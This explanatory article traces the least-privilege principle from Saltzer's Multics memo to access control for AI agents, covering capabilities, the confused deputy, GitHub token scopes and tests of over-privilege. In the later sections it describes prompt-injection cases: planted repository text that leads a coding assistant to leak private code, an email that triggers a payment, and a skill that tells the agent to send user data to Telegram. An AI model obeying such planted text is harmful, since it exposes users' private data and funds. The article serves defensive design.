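# Least privilege in access control and AI agent permissions: its meanings and its formal expression

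## Where the principle comes from and the terms it needs

The principle of least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or user should hold only the permissions its job requires. A backup account, for example, has to read files and write copies of them, but it doesn't need to install software, so its owner should withhold that permission even if nobody distrusts the backup program. Engineers apply the rule to operating systems, cloud accounts and phone apps, and more recently to AI systems that act on a user's behalf. To apply it exactly, they must define what counts as a permission, which job the permissions are for, and what makes one set of permissions smaller than another.

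### From a memo on Multics to a general rule

The name appears in a short memo of February 1973. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, wrote it for colleagues at Project MAC, a computing laboratory at MIT, and credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the National Security Agency, who had once worked on the project. The principle, as Saltzer put it there, is that "every program should be granted the least privilege necessary to get its job done". (The memo was an informal working paper and carried a notice asking other publications not to refer to it, which may be why the principle usually goes under Saltzer's name and not Edwards's.)

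Multics was a time-sharing operating system, which many people could use at once, and the group wanted a version that someone could certify as secure. Saltzer took it as obvious that a complex system should have no unnecessary connections between its parts. Edwards's principle also rules out potential unnecessary connections. If program A could write to program B's data, an auditor who wants to vouch for B has to read A as well, even if A never writes there, but the auditor can ignore A if it has no way to do so.

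Saltzer's examples show how limiting a program's privileges reduces what a certifier has to check. Multics had concentric rings, with the central supervisor in ring zero. The command processor, which carries out what users type, ran outside ring zero, so someone certifying the traffic controller, the part of the supervisor that shares the processor among running programs, did not have to check whether the command processor wrote into the Active Process Table.

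The problem was worse inside ring zero. A program there, written in the language PL/I, could access only the variables it declared, unless one of them was a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address), which let it reach any data item in the ring. To certify the traffic controller, an auditor would have to inspect every ring-zero program that used pointers. Saltzer concluded that unnecessary pointers violate the principle, but said that forbidding them would not be enough to satisfy it. He had not yet found a case where the principle seriously conflicted with the system's purpose, and he thought most violations came from short-term programming convenience.

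Two later wordings are better known. In a 1974 article on Multics in *Communications of the ACM*, Saltzer wrote that "every program and every privileged user" should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". The version most people now quote appeared a year later in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where Saltzer and Schroeder extended the rule to "every program and every user" and asked for "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

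The most visible change is that the rule covers more. The 1973 memo covers only programs, the 1974 article adds users with special powers, and the 1975 version covers all programs and users. Two smaller changes may be only stylistic, but they matter. The 1973 rule governs what somebody grants to a program, while the later versions govern what a program or user operates with, and a user can hold a permission for years without using it. The wording also changes from "least privilege", an amount, to "the least set of privileges", a collection whose members can be listed and compared with those of another collection. None of the three versions defines the job for which the privileges are needed.

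The stated reasons for the principle also changed. In 1973, Saltzer gave a shorter audit as the benefit. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote first that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and second that it leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. They compare it to the military rule of "need-to-know" and present it as one of eight design principles, which they regard as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one of them deserves a careful second look, which may show that the breach is harmless.

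### Who may do what

A **subject** is anything that acts on a system and can be granted or refused access, whether a person, a program or an AI agent. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a "principal". A **resource** is something subjects act on, such as a file. A **permission** is an approved operation on a resource, so reading a file and writing to it are two permissions. "Privilege" means the same as "permission" and is now used mainly in the name of the principle.

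People usually lay these out in an access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each resource. Here is an invented one for a small software team. "Issues" are the bug reports and requests that people file against a project.

| | Issues of project A | Code of project A | Code of private project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| **Build program** | none | read | none |
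| **Coding assistant** | read | none | none |

This matrix grants eight of 18 possible permissions, since each of its nine cells allows up to two operations. Each row shows everything one subject may do, and each column shows everyone who may use one resource. Real systems tend to store permissions either by row or by column. Saltzer and Schroeder call a system "list-oriented" if each resource has a list of the subjects who may use it, and "ticket-oriented" if each subject holds unforgeable tickets for the resources it may use.

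A **policy** is the set of rules that determine which steps a subject may take. The matrix is about the simplest policy, and many reasonable rules do not fit into its cells. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a file that people may open only on weekdays between nine and four, a file that users may change only if two of them agree, and a file from which a user may learn the average of its values but not the individual values.

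The matrix also describes a single moment. A **state** is a snapshot of the whole system: what the files contain, which programs are running, and the current matrix. A **transition** is a step from one state to another, written as a pair (*s*, *t*), where *s* is the state before the step and *t* is the state after it. Suppose the matrix above belongs to state *s*₀. The developer then adds "read" to the bottom right-hand cell, and the system moves to *s*₁. The assistant itself has not changed, but the policy now allows it to open project B's code, which was forbidden in *s*₀.

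Changes of this kind make even simple questions hard to answer. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access file X. To find out, one must look up his cell, then check whether he may change the list of people who may open X, then whether he may change the list of people who may change *that* list, and so on. Taking access away is also awkward. If an owner withdraws a permission while somebody is using the file, the system can either cut that person off in the middle of their work or let them finish, which is bad if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive.

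### Denial by default, and a check on every access

Enforcing an access matrix requires a **monitor**, a mechanism outside the subject that checks each attempted step and can block it. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with a guard at its door who compares something he knows with something the visitor has.

Their first real guard is a piece of hardware between the processor and the memory. It holds two numbers: the lowest address that the running program may use (the base) and how far beyond it the program may go (the bound). If the base is 5,000 and the bound is 300, the program can reach nothing below 5,000 or past 5,300, whatever its code does. This protection would fail if the program could load new numbers into the guard, so the hardware accepts them only while a particular bit is on. A user program can turn that bit on only by handing control to the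 supervisor at the same moment. The guard therefore needs protection too, and most of the work in a real system is making sure that this chain of protection ends in a mechanism that user programs can't tamper with.

Two of the eight principles govern how the monitor behaves. The first is denial by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "fail-safe defaults" and trace to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. The policy lists what subjects may do, and the monitor refuses everything else, so an empty cell in the matrix means no access. The alternative is to list what subjects may *not* do and allow everything else. Both approaches can describe the same matrix at first, but they differ when someone forgets to update the policy. If the team starts a project C and forgets to add it, denial by default prevents anyone from opening the project, and someone soon complains. Under the alternative, everybody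 can open it, including the assistant, and people may never complain because nothing has stopped working.

The second is complete mediation, which means the monitor checks every access to every object, including during startup, crash recovery and maintenance. The monitor also needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request, because if it mistakes the build program for the developer, it will apply the wrong row. Saltzer and Schroeder were particularly wary of saving time by remembering an earlier answer. If the monitor approves the assistant's first read of a file and reuses that approval for the next thousand reads, an owner who removes the permission after the first read won't stop the later ones unless the system also updates the remembered answer.

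A system can satisfy both principles and still violate least privilege. If someone copies the developer's row into the assistant's row, the monitor will still check each access and refuse whatever the matrix does not list, but it will let the assistant rewrite project B's private code because the matrix now lists that access. The matrix alone does not show the violation, because checking least privilege means comparing the assistant's row with what the assistant is for, and the matrix does not record that purpose.

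### An assistant with too large a key

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an AI agent, roughly, as a system that combines a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text) with tools, credentials and an objective, and that chooses its own actions in pursuit of the objective. The model takes in the user's request and produces a **tool call**, a request to run an external function such as reading a file or sending a message. Software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next call. A credential is a password, key or token that lets the agent exercise permissions someone has granted. The services the agent uses mostly rely on access controls that engineers built for people and ordinary programs. Those controls treat the agent as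 another subject, even though nobody has written down in advance which calls it will make.

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a developer who connects a coding assistant to GitHub, which stores software projects in "repositories", and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The assistant connects through the GitHub MCP server, a program that presents GitHub's functions as tools in a standard format, the Model Context Protocol. It needs only two read-only tools on that one repository. But the developer has signed it in using a "classic" personal access token with the `repo` scope, which gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can reach. Such broad access has reportedly been exploited through an instruction planted in a public repository.

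GitHub's documentation supports these figures. In the documentation that GitHub (2026) published with version 1.4.0 of the server in June, the five groups of tools that are on by default contain 41 tools by a direct count, and 16 of them write. Parkinson and colleagues cite a release from August, so small differences are possible. Two of the 41 look up teams within an organisation and require a different scope, which leaves 39 for a token that carries only `repo`. The server hides the other two because it now filters its tools by the token's permissions, a feature that GitHub (2026) announced in January. Parkinson and colleagues do not name the two tools that the summary needs, but `list_issues`, which lists a repository's issues, and `issue_read`, which fetches one issue or its comments, fit the description. The total can exceed 40, because the developer can switch on further groups, such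 as the one that starts automated build jobs, and the same scope opens many of those as well.

Counting tools understates the excess, because each tool works on many repositories. If the developer has 50 repositories, the two reading tools alone allow 100 combinations of tool and repository, but the job needs only two. The token also permits more than the server's tools do. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, `repo` covers reading and writing code in public and private repositories, along with collaborators, invitations and some organisation resources. However, a scope never gives a token access that the user lacks. When GitHub (2022) introduced a replacement, it noted that classic tokens could last forever.

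The server's documentation gives `repo` as the required scope for both `list_issues` and `issue_read`. A developer who uses only classic scopes and carefully picks the narrowest one listed still ends up with write access to everything, because the system offers no narrower scope.

The replacement, a "fine-grained" token, divides access into more than 50 permissions, each of which the user sets to no access, read, or read and write. GitHub gave the example of a token that can only read issues. But according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, fine-grained tokens do not work for contributing to public repositories where the user is not a member, so a developer who does this has a reason to keep a classic token.

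A fine-grained token with read access to one repository's issues would be enough for the summary. It would not be enough for the developer's next request in Parkinson and colleagues' example, which is to fix a failing build, because that requires writing code. The request after that may concern a different repository.

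## What counts as a privilege

The coding assistant's row in the access matrix lists the operations it may perform itself. It can often cause others by getting another program to act. Suppose the developer lets it comment on issues, and the build program publishes a new release whenever a comment contains the word "ship". The assistant can then publish a release, although no cell in its row allows it to. A rule that limits privileges could limit only the entries in the row, or it could limit everything the assistant can cause. A system may satisfy one version of the rule without satisfying the other.

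### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do to the objects it can reach directly, while its authority covers every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. In the paper's example, a program called Alice has permission to read the file `/etc/passwd` and a program called Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file but still lacks permission. Bob's authority depends on Alice's permissions to read the file and to talk to Bob, and on Alice's code passing the text along. An access matrix records the two permissions but not the code.

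This makes authority harder to work out. Someone who knows only the permissions can look for a chain of them that leads from the file to Bob. If there is none, Bob cannot get the contents by any route the system officially provides. If there is one, he might. Miller and Shapiro call this an arrangement-only bound, and using it amounts to treating every program as hostile. A reviewer who has also read Alice's code, and found that it sends Bob only the file's line count, can set a tighter bound. Permissions can also change, and under some rules for changing them, no algorithm can decide whether Bob will ever get a given permission. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions that distinguish current from eventual authority, and bounds based on behaviour from bounds based only on who is connected to whom.

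Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means least permission or least authority, and see "an enormous difference" between the two. They prefer least authority, which two Unix commands for copying a file illustrate. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's shell gives `cp` two file names, and `cp` has to open the files itself. Since the user might have typed any names, `cp` needs access to every file the user can read or write. Its least authority over files is therefore all of the user's. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and gives `cat` the open connections. `cat` needs no other access, although on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with the user's full access.

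The result is the same, so the size of the smallest workable grant depends on how the request reaches the program. An open connection like this works as a **capability**, a reference that both identifies an object and lets its holder use it. A name only identifies the object, so permission to use it must come from elsewhere. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) concludes from this that people who treat security as separate from programming don't know what least authority would be, because that depends on the requests that users and programs make.

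*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) considers programs written by different people and then combined so that they can cooperate, which creates a risk that they will damage each other's work instead. Its framework is meant to allow the interactions that cooperation needs while keeping that risk small. Counting each program's permissions separately would not help much, because the damage comes from the interactions. Blockchain Commons' *Least Necessary*, which quotes Miller's thesis on the two readings of the principle, describes the problem as transitive authority, meaning that a user without access to a resource may still be able to use a program that has access.

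### Hardy's confused deputy

The best-known case of this comes from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time in the 1970s. Hardy (1988) calls it a nearly true story in *The Confused Deputy*, with inessential details changed.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff changed the compiler so that it also recorded which language features people used, in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.
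3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing. The operating system saw the licence and agreed.
5. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy argues that making the compiler check the file name would not solve the problem. The compiler can't refuse all names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because some users may legitimately write to that directory, and the directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed.

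Hardy's explanation is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some applications soon needed more than two, and there were other kinds of authority besides file access. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user who could not write to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not make the compiler write to it by typing its name.

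Cutting the compiler's permissions down to the least set would have reduced the damage without removing the confusion. The compiler needed to write to one file and its licence covered a whole directory, so a narrower licence would have saved the billing records. But Hardy adds that the statistics file needs protection as well. A user could have named (SYSX)STAT as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics using a permission it did need.

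*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy as a case in which a user *U* lacks a privilege (*o*, *r*), meaning the right *r* over the object *o*, a deputy *D* has it, *U* sends *D* a request, and *D* exercises the privilege as a consequence. This definition covers the loss of the billing file, but it also covers the compiler's normal behaviour, because the compiler writes to the statistics file whenever a user runs it, and the user has no permission to write there. The four conditions leave out what Hardy thought essential, that the compiler's licence was intended for writing the statistics and the user's own authority for writing the debugging output.

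### Text that acts like a request

Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack that follows the same pattern. A coding assistant read an instruction planted in a public repository, then read its user's private repositories and published what it found.

| | Hardy's compiler | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **What the outsider supplies** | a file name | text in a public repository |
| **What the outsider may not do** | write to the billing file | read the private repositories |
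| **Why the deputy can do it** | the licence for SYSX | the user's access token |
| **Result** | the billing records are lost | private data becomes public |

The token works for anyone who presents it, whatever prompted the request. *Proof-of-Continuity* identifies this as a general weakness of systems in which anyone who holds a token can use every permission it carries.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the older case. The model's decisions depend on the text it receives and are partly random. Authority passes through several parties, such as the user, the company running the agent and any sub-agents. The hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's output, whereas a compiler would have received an explicit command. In the paper's worked example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and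 one message contains text requesting a side effect, such as a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request. The service receiving the call can verify who is calling, but it can't detect that an email caused the call.

Which attacks a monitor stops depends on whose permissions it compares with the agent's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses a permission that the authenticated user, who started the task, does not have. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can read the personnel database. The repository attack does not meet this definition, since the developer who started the task is allowed to read all the private repositories. It does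 meet the definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* if *U* is whoever wrote the planted text. A monitor that checked every tool call against the permissions of the user who started the task would therefore refuse the salary request but allow the repository attack.

The assistant also can't ignore every instruction it finds while working. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is summarising an issue, discovers that it depends on another issue, and decides to summarise both. This is useful, but it relies on the same ability that an attacker exploits. The paper also points out that if a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can still look for the remaining 1%. A reviewer therefore can't establish the tighter kind of bound on the assistant's authority. Reading Alice's code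 could show that she sends Bob only a line count, but nobody can read a language model's weights and establish what it will do with every possible text, so a cautious reviewer has to assume that the assistant may do anything its permissions allow.

### Harmless alone, dangerous together

Under that assumption, the repository attack needed access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send something out. Each is ordinary on its own. An assistant that reads private code but can't send anything out leaks nothing, and one that reads strangers' text and posts public replies has no private data to leak. Parkinson and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the combination and not from any single call. A fine-grained token for the summary would have stopped the attack because it gives no access to the private repositories and no way to publish.

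The Agents Rule of Two, a guideline that Parkinson and colleagues build into their own proposal, forbids an agent to combine three properties within one session: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data, and the power to change things or send data out. A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time cannot express this rule, because an agent may then hold any combination of the approved permissions. Three properties make eight combinations, counting the empty one, and the rule forbids only the combination of all three. To exclude it, the reviewer must remove one property altogether, which also excludes three combinations that the rule allows.

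A review of current permissions can also miss risks created by earlier ones. Suppose an assistant reads private code, gives up that permission and then gains permission to post publicly. It never holds both permissions at once, but the code is still in its context (the text that the model takes as input), so the assistant can post it. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make the properties "sticky". The component that issues credentials records every property the agent has held since the session began and refuses any request that would complete the set. The record lasts until the system discards the agent's context.

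Some jobs do require all three. A maintainer may want an assistant to read a stranger's bug report, look at private code and post an explanation where the stranger can see it. Capabilities can confine the assistant to that code and that issue, but they can't keep secrets out of the explanation. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which describes a system for passing narrowed capabilities from one agent to another, proves this limit. A monitor can't prevent a leak to an authorised destination that outsiders can see if it considers neither the content nor the quantity of what an agent sends. Something else has to inspect the content, or decide which private information the agent may release.

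### Least autonomy

A dangerous combination of permissions may be spread across several agents, so that no single agent holds it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient here because it covers what each identity can access, while agents can combine, approve and amplify one another's permissions. The paper proposes an additional criterion, least autonomy, which also considers what an agent might achieve through the agents it can influence.

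In the theory, a company's agents form a graph. An arrow runs from agent *U* to agent *V* if the two "meet" and the potential influence reaches a threshold *θ* that the company chooses. They meet if *U* can write to something that *V* can read, or if they can message each other directly.

To measure potential influence, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments. If the smallest unit containing two different resources is at depth *D* of the tree, their basic distance is 1/2^(2*D*+1), so it falls to a quarter with each additional level they share. A multiplier between 1 and 2 raises the distance for sensitive resources. When *U* and *V* meet at a shared resource, *U*'s potential influence on *V* is the greatest distance between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read. An agent's "effective autonomy" is the set of its own actions and those of every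 agent it can reach by following arrows.

Two agents from Parisel's worked example, here called the payments agent and the release agent, show this. The payments agent can write to the company's wire transfers and to a queue of signing authorisations, both in Finance. The release agent can read the same queue and a release manifest in Engineering. The resources farthest apart are the wire transfers and the manifest. The smallest unit containing both is Operations, at depth 1, which gives a basic distance of 1/8, and the multiplier of 1.75 raises this to 0.21875. Parisel sets *θ* at exactly this value, so there is an arrow from the payments agent to the release agent. The payments agent has two permissions of its own, but its effective autonomy contains four actions. The release agent's effective autonomy contains only its own two, because there is no arrow back to the payments agent.

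The company's policy also states that the queue can authorise access to the manifest. The payments agent can therefore approve access for an agent it can influence, which Parisel counts as potential collusion. Influence in the opposite direction also counts, since an agent seeking access might manipulate the agent that approves it. So does influence between parts of the company that the policy is meant to keep separate. A system satisfies least autonomy if it has no such cases, the policy explicitly allows every arrow, and no agent's effective autonomy spans a distance greater than a second limit, 0.5 in the example. Both agents are within that limit, so they would have passed the check on individual agents.

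Parisel says that an arrow represents possible exposure and is not evidence that data flows or that one agent commands another. In the example, the arrow's strength comes from the wire transfers and the manifest, but the agents are connected only through the queue, and the model does not establish that an entry there could make the release agent misuse the manifest. The graph can also omit real influence. Elsewhere in the same example, one agent writes decisions that release a resource to another agent, but there is no arrow because the decisions and the resource are in the same part of Finance, which makes the score only about 0.014.

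Parisel's argument that least privilege is insufficient succeeds against least permission, since neither agent's list reveals the connection. It is much weaker against least authority, because Miller and Shapiro's definition already included effects that a program causes through other programs. Their arrangement-only bound comes from following chains of permissions, much as effective autonomy comes from following arrows. Parisel, who does not cite them, contributes three things beyond their account: a measure of distance, explicit treatment of approvals, and a procedure that a company could run on its own records.

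Least autonomy also differs from both readings of least privilege in that none of its conditions refers to a job. Suppose an agent needs one file in Finance, has access to two, and shares no resource or message channel with any other agent. It satisfies all three conditions, although one of its permissions is unnecessary. Letting it delete a file as well as read it would make no difference, because two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, which Parisel lists as a limitation. The criterion limits influence and reach, but a company would still need least privilege to remove permissions that nobody needs, which is why Parisel presents least autonomy as a complement.

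The repository attack would be a hard case for it because the attack involved one assistant and one outsider, and the outsider was not one of the company's agents. Unless somebody added the outsider to the graph, there would be no arrow to examine, and only the limit on a single agent's span could raise an alarm.

### Inferences and computations as privileges

Machine learning researchers have extended the word "privilege" beyond operations on resources. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) defines a privilege as the ability to learn the value of an attribute, such as a person's gender. The paper considers a person who uses an online service, for example to verify their identity from a photograph. To avoid giving the provider the photograph, the person's device sends a "representation", a set of numbers computed from the photograph.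 Other researchers had hoped for representations that contain only what the task needs, and the paper's definition makes this goal precise.

The provider must learn at least the answer to the task, *Y*, and whatever follows from it. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage. A representation *Z* satisfies least privilege up to a factor *k* (which they write as a power of two) if, for every attribute *S*, someone who sees both *Z* and *Y* is at most *k* times as likely to guess *S* correctly as someone who sees only *Y*. With *k* = 1, the representation reveals nothing beyond the answer.

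They also prove that if *Z* satisfies least privilege up to a factor *k*, it can't improve the accuracy of predicting *Y* by more than a factor of *k* over always guessing the most common answer. If the most common answer is right 50% of the time and the service must be right 90% of the time, accuracy has to improve by a factor of 1.8, so no *k* below 1.8 can hold for every other attribute, whatever method produces the representation. At *k* = 1 the representation has to be constant or random, which makes it useless.

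The proof assumes that every possible answer has a nonzero probability for every input. This is reasonable for judgements such as whether a face is smiling, where people label the same picture differently. If the input fully determines the answer, the trade-off disappears, because the device can compute the answer and send only that. The theorem also shows only that some attribute leaks, not which one, so it may be one that nobody minds revealing.

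This keeps access control's central comparison between what a party can do and what its task requires. But no monitor checks each use of the representation. Once the provider has it, the provider can draw inferences from it for years, and the user can't withdraw a particular inference the way an owner withdraws read access to a file. Privilege also comes in degrees here, because a representation can make a guess slightly better without revealing the answer.

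In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) define privilege as the internal computation that a language model can reach while it processes a request. A deployer sets a level *g* for each request, and a higher level must make available everything that a lower one does. They object that most providers give every user the same model with all of its abilities, and that filters on its output leave those abilities in place.

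They implement this in the large matrices that make up most of a model, replacing each matrix *W* with a product *BA*. At level *g*, the model uses only the first *g* columns of *B* and the first *g* rows of *A*. At *g* = 1, the matrix's outputs all lie on a single line. At *g* = 2, they lie in a plane containing that line, and so on up to the full matrix. The model's stored weights stay the same, so the deployer can raise the level again for the next request. One component collects signals about the request, another chooses *g*, and a third applies it. The stated aim is to use the lowest average *g* that still meets a performance requirement.

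Of the two extensions, this one is closer to ordinary access control, because a mechanism the deployer controls applies a limit to each request and can lift it again. Rauba and colleagues report that they can suppress chosen abilities with limited damage to others. However, the scheme has no list of named permissions. A reviewer can see what an entry such as "read the issues of project A" allows, but can learn only by testing which abilities survive at *g* = 40. The scheme also leaves permissions outside the model unchanged. If the coding assistant ran at a low level with the developer's classic token, it might be worse at writing code, but the token would still give it access to every private repository.

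## Which job the permissions are for

Whatever counts as a privilege, applying least privilege means comparing it with a job, and jobs vary widely in scope. The coding assistant may work for the same developer for a year, spend ten minutes of that year summarising the issues in one repository, and spend one second of those ten minutes fetching a single issue. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule could apply to any of these three jobs.

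### Role, task and step

Suppose again that the developer has 50 repositories. A slightly simplified list of what the assistant needs looks like this:

| Unit | The assistant's job | Permissions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Role** | help the developer with all their projects | read and write issues and code in 50 repositories |
| **Task** | summarise the open issues in one repository | list and read issues in that repository |
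| **Task** | fix a failing build in one repository | read and write code in that repository |
| **Step** | find out why the build fails | read code in that repository |

A task's permissions have to cover all its steps, and a role's permissions have to cover every task that might come up, so the more broadly the job is defined, the more permissions it needs. The classic token that was far too broad for the summary fits the role fairly closely. Two people can agree about everything the token allows and still disagree about whether it violates least privilege, because one is judging it against the role and the other against the task.

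Official definitions do not settle whether permissions should fit an agent's role or its current task. The Orange Book, a US Defense Department standard from the 1980s for evaluating secure computers, tied privileges to the tasks a subject is authorised to perform. NIST, the US standards agency, lists least privilege as control AC-6 in its catalogue of security controls. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases NIST's definition as the minimum access necessary for assigned tasks. If the developer's assistant is authorised to delete old repositories but nobody has asked it to, the permission to delete satisfies the Orange Book's definition and arguably fails NIST's. But an assigned task could be a standing duty or a single request, so NIST's definition allows either reading.

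An organisation can also use several units at once. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, Amazon's guidance for companies that run agents on AWS, recommends broad limits on the role an agent runs under and narrower ones on each call. The agent then cannot exceed the role's limits, even if someone loosens the agent's own policy.

### Three tests of need

After choosing a unit, a reviewer has to find out which permissions the job needs, and can use one of three tests. In the plan test, the reviewer writes down in advance how the agent will do the job and grants the permissions that plan requires. In the log test, the reviewer looks at the logs and keeps the permissions the agent has used. In the removal test, the reviewer takes a permission away and sees whether the job fails.

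The log test is popular because software can apply it without understanding the job. AWS offers a tool that generates policies from recorded activity, and advises companies to look for unused access every quarter and remove what they no longer need. The removal test is closest to the ordinary meaning of "necessary", but it requires running the job a second time, or at least making a good guess about how that run would go.

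An agent's use of a permission is poor evidence that its job requires it. Wu and colleagues describe a published add-on for agents called "deep-work", which records and charts a user's working sessions. When the user asks for the last seven days, the add-on's instructions also direct the agent to send the report, network settings and traces of the user's command history to an outside Telegram account. A policy generated from the log of that run would permit sending all this, because the agent did so during the run.

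Lack of use is also poor evidence that a permission is unnecessary. Suppose an agent publishes a company's software and has permission to revoke the signing key, which customers' computers use to check that a release is genuine. The agent should revoke the key only if someone steals it, which happens at random, say once every five years on average.

- **Plan test:** a plan for ordinary releases leaves the permission out. A plan with a section on stolen keys includes it.
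- **Log test:** a 90-day log will show no use about 95% of the time, so a quarterly review would nearly always recommend removal. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one use, the reviewer would need about 15 years of logs.
- **Removal test:** an ordinary release succeeds without the permission, but the response to a theft fails.

The removal test gives two results because it is applied to two different jobs. The task of publishing a release doesn't require the permission, but the role of looking after releases does if it includes dealing with thefts. A reviewer applying the test to a role therefore has to include rare situations, which won't appear in ordinary logs.

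The company could instead withhold the permission until an alarm goes off. AWS recommends this kind of "just-in-time" access for operations that need elevated permissions. The agent would then have no dangerous permissions on ordinary days, but the service that grants them would have to keep working during the emergency and refuse some requests. If it approved every request, the agent could revoke the key at any time, and so would have had the authority all along in Miller and Shapiro's sense.

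### Over-privilege by plan and by log

**Over-privilege** means holding or using permissions the job doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures, based on different tests of need: 99.8% of about 447,000 GitHub workflows had too much access, and identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions.

A workflow is an automated procedure, such as building and testing a project whenever someone changes its code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% of them could write to the repository when they should only have been able to read it.

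Koishybayev and colleagues argue that workflows in general need to read code and write to deployments (the places where finished software goes), which is enough for most of their goals, and so should not be able to change the code. By that standard, a workflow that reformats code and saves the result has too much access, even though its job requires it. Such cases are unlikely to explain much of a figure as high as 99.8%. A more likely explanation is that GitHub gave every workflow write access by default, even one that ran when somebody commented on an issue, and hardly anyone changed the setting.

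According to Palo Alto Networks, a security company, GitHub changed the default for new organisations in February 2023 to read-only access to code, packages and basic project information. The 99.8% figure describes the earlier default, so it can't be taken as the current rate.

The 1% cloud figure, which Microsoft (2023) gave in a blog post, comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023). It draws on more than 500 risk assessments and covers people and "workload identities", such as apps and scripts. This is a log test, but Microsoft does not explain how it calculated the figure or over what period. It does give a period for a related figure, that over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the last 90 days. The report also advertises a Microsoft product for finding and removing unused permissions.

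The percentage of permissions used is low partly because cloud services have so many. Microsoft counted over 40,000 permissions that companies could grant, and said that more than half of all identities had every permission on every resource. An administrator with 40,000 permissions would have to use 400 different ones to reach even 1%. The excess is still enormous, and some of it is surely dangerous, but the percentage doesn't show which of the unused 99% are needed in an emergency, as the power to revoke a stolen key is.

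A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the share of permissions used at 2% of 51,000. This isn't clear evidence of an improvement, because the wording could mean either that each identity used 2% of the permissions it held or that all identities together used only about 1,000 of the 51,000 kinds of permission.

### Over-privilege by removal

Wu and colleagues apply the removal test to "skills", packages of written instructions and optional scripts that extend what an agent can do. One of their examples is a skill that analyses a code repository. A user may ask it to include details of the host computer and send the report to a configured address, or may ask only for a local summary of risky changes. Collecting those details and sending the report is part of the skill's job under the first request, but exceeds it under the second.

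Their definition makes this exact. Let *σ* be a skill and *p* the user's prompt. The trace *τ*(*σ*, *p*) is the ordered list of actions the agent takes, and *σ* ⊖ *a* is the same skill with action *a* removed or disabled. Then:

- Unnec*σ*(*a*, *p*) holds when CorePres*p*(*τ*(*σ*, *p*), *τ*(*σ* ⊖ *a*, *p*)) and GoalSat*p*(*τ*(*σ*, *p*), *τ*(*σ* ⊖ *a*, *p*)) both hold.
- OverPriv*σ*(*a*, *p*) holds when type(*a*) ∈ *T* and either Auth*p*(*a*) is false or Unnec*σ*(*a*, *p*) holds.

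CorePres means the second run keeps the main steps and side effects the prompt requires. GoalSat means this run still achieves the user's goal, though the output may differ. *T* is a list of sensitive kinds of action, such as reading private data, sending data out and running commands. Auth means the action falls within what the prompt authorises, including which data the agent uses and where it sends them.

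The word "either" makes this definition stricter than a removal test alone. Reading the user's bank records counts as over-privileged if the request didn't authorize it, even when the task can't succeed without it. The definition also covers only actions the agent takes, so an unused permission never counts, however dangerous it is. And because the test removes one action at a time, it can classify two interchangeable actions as both unnecessary even though the task needs one of them.

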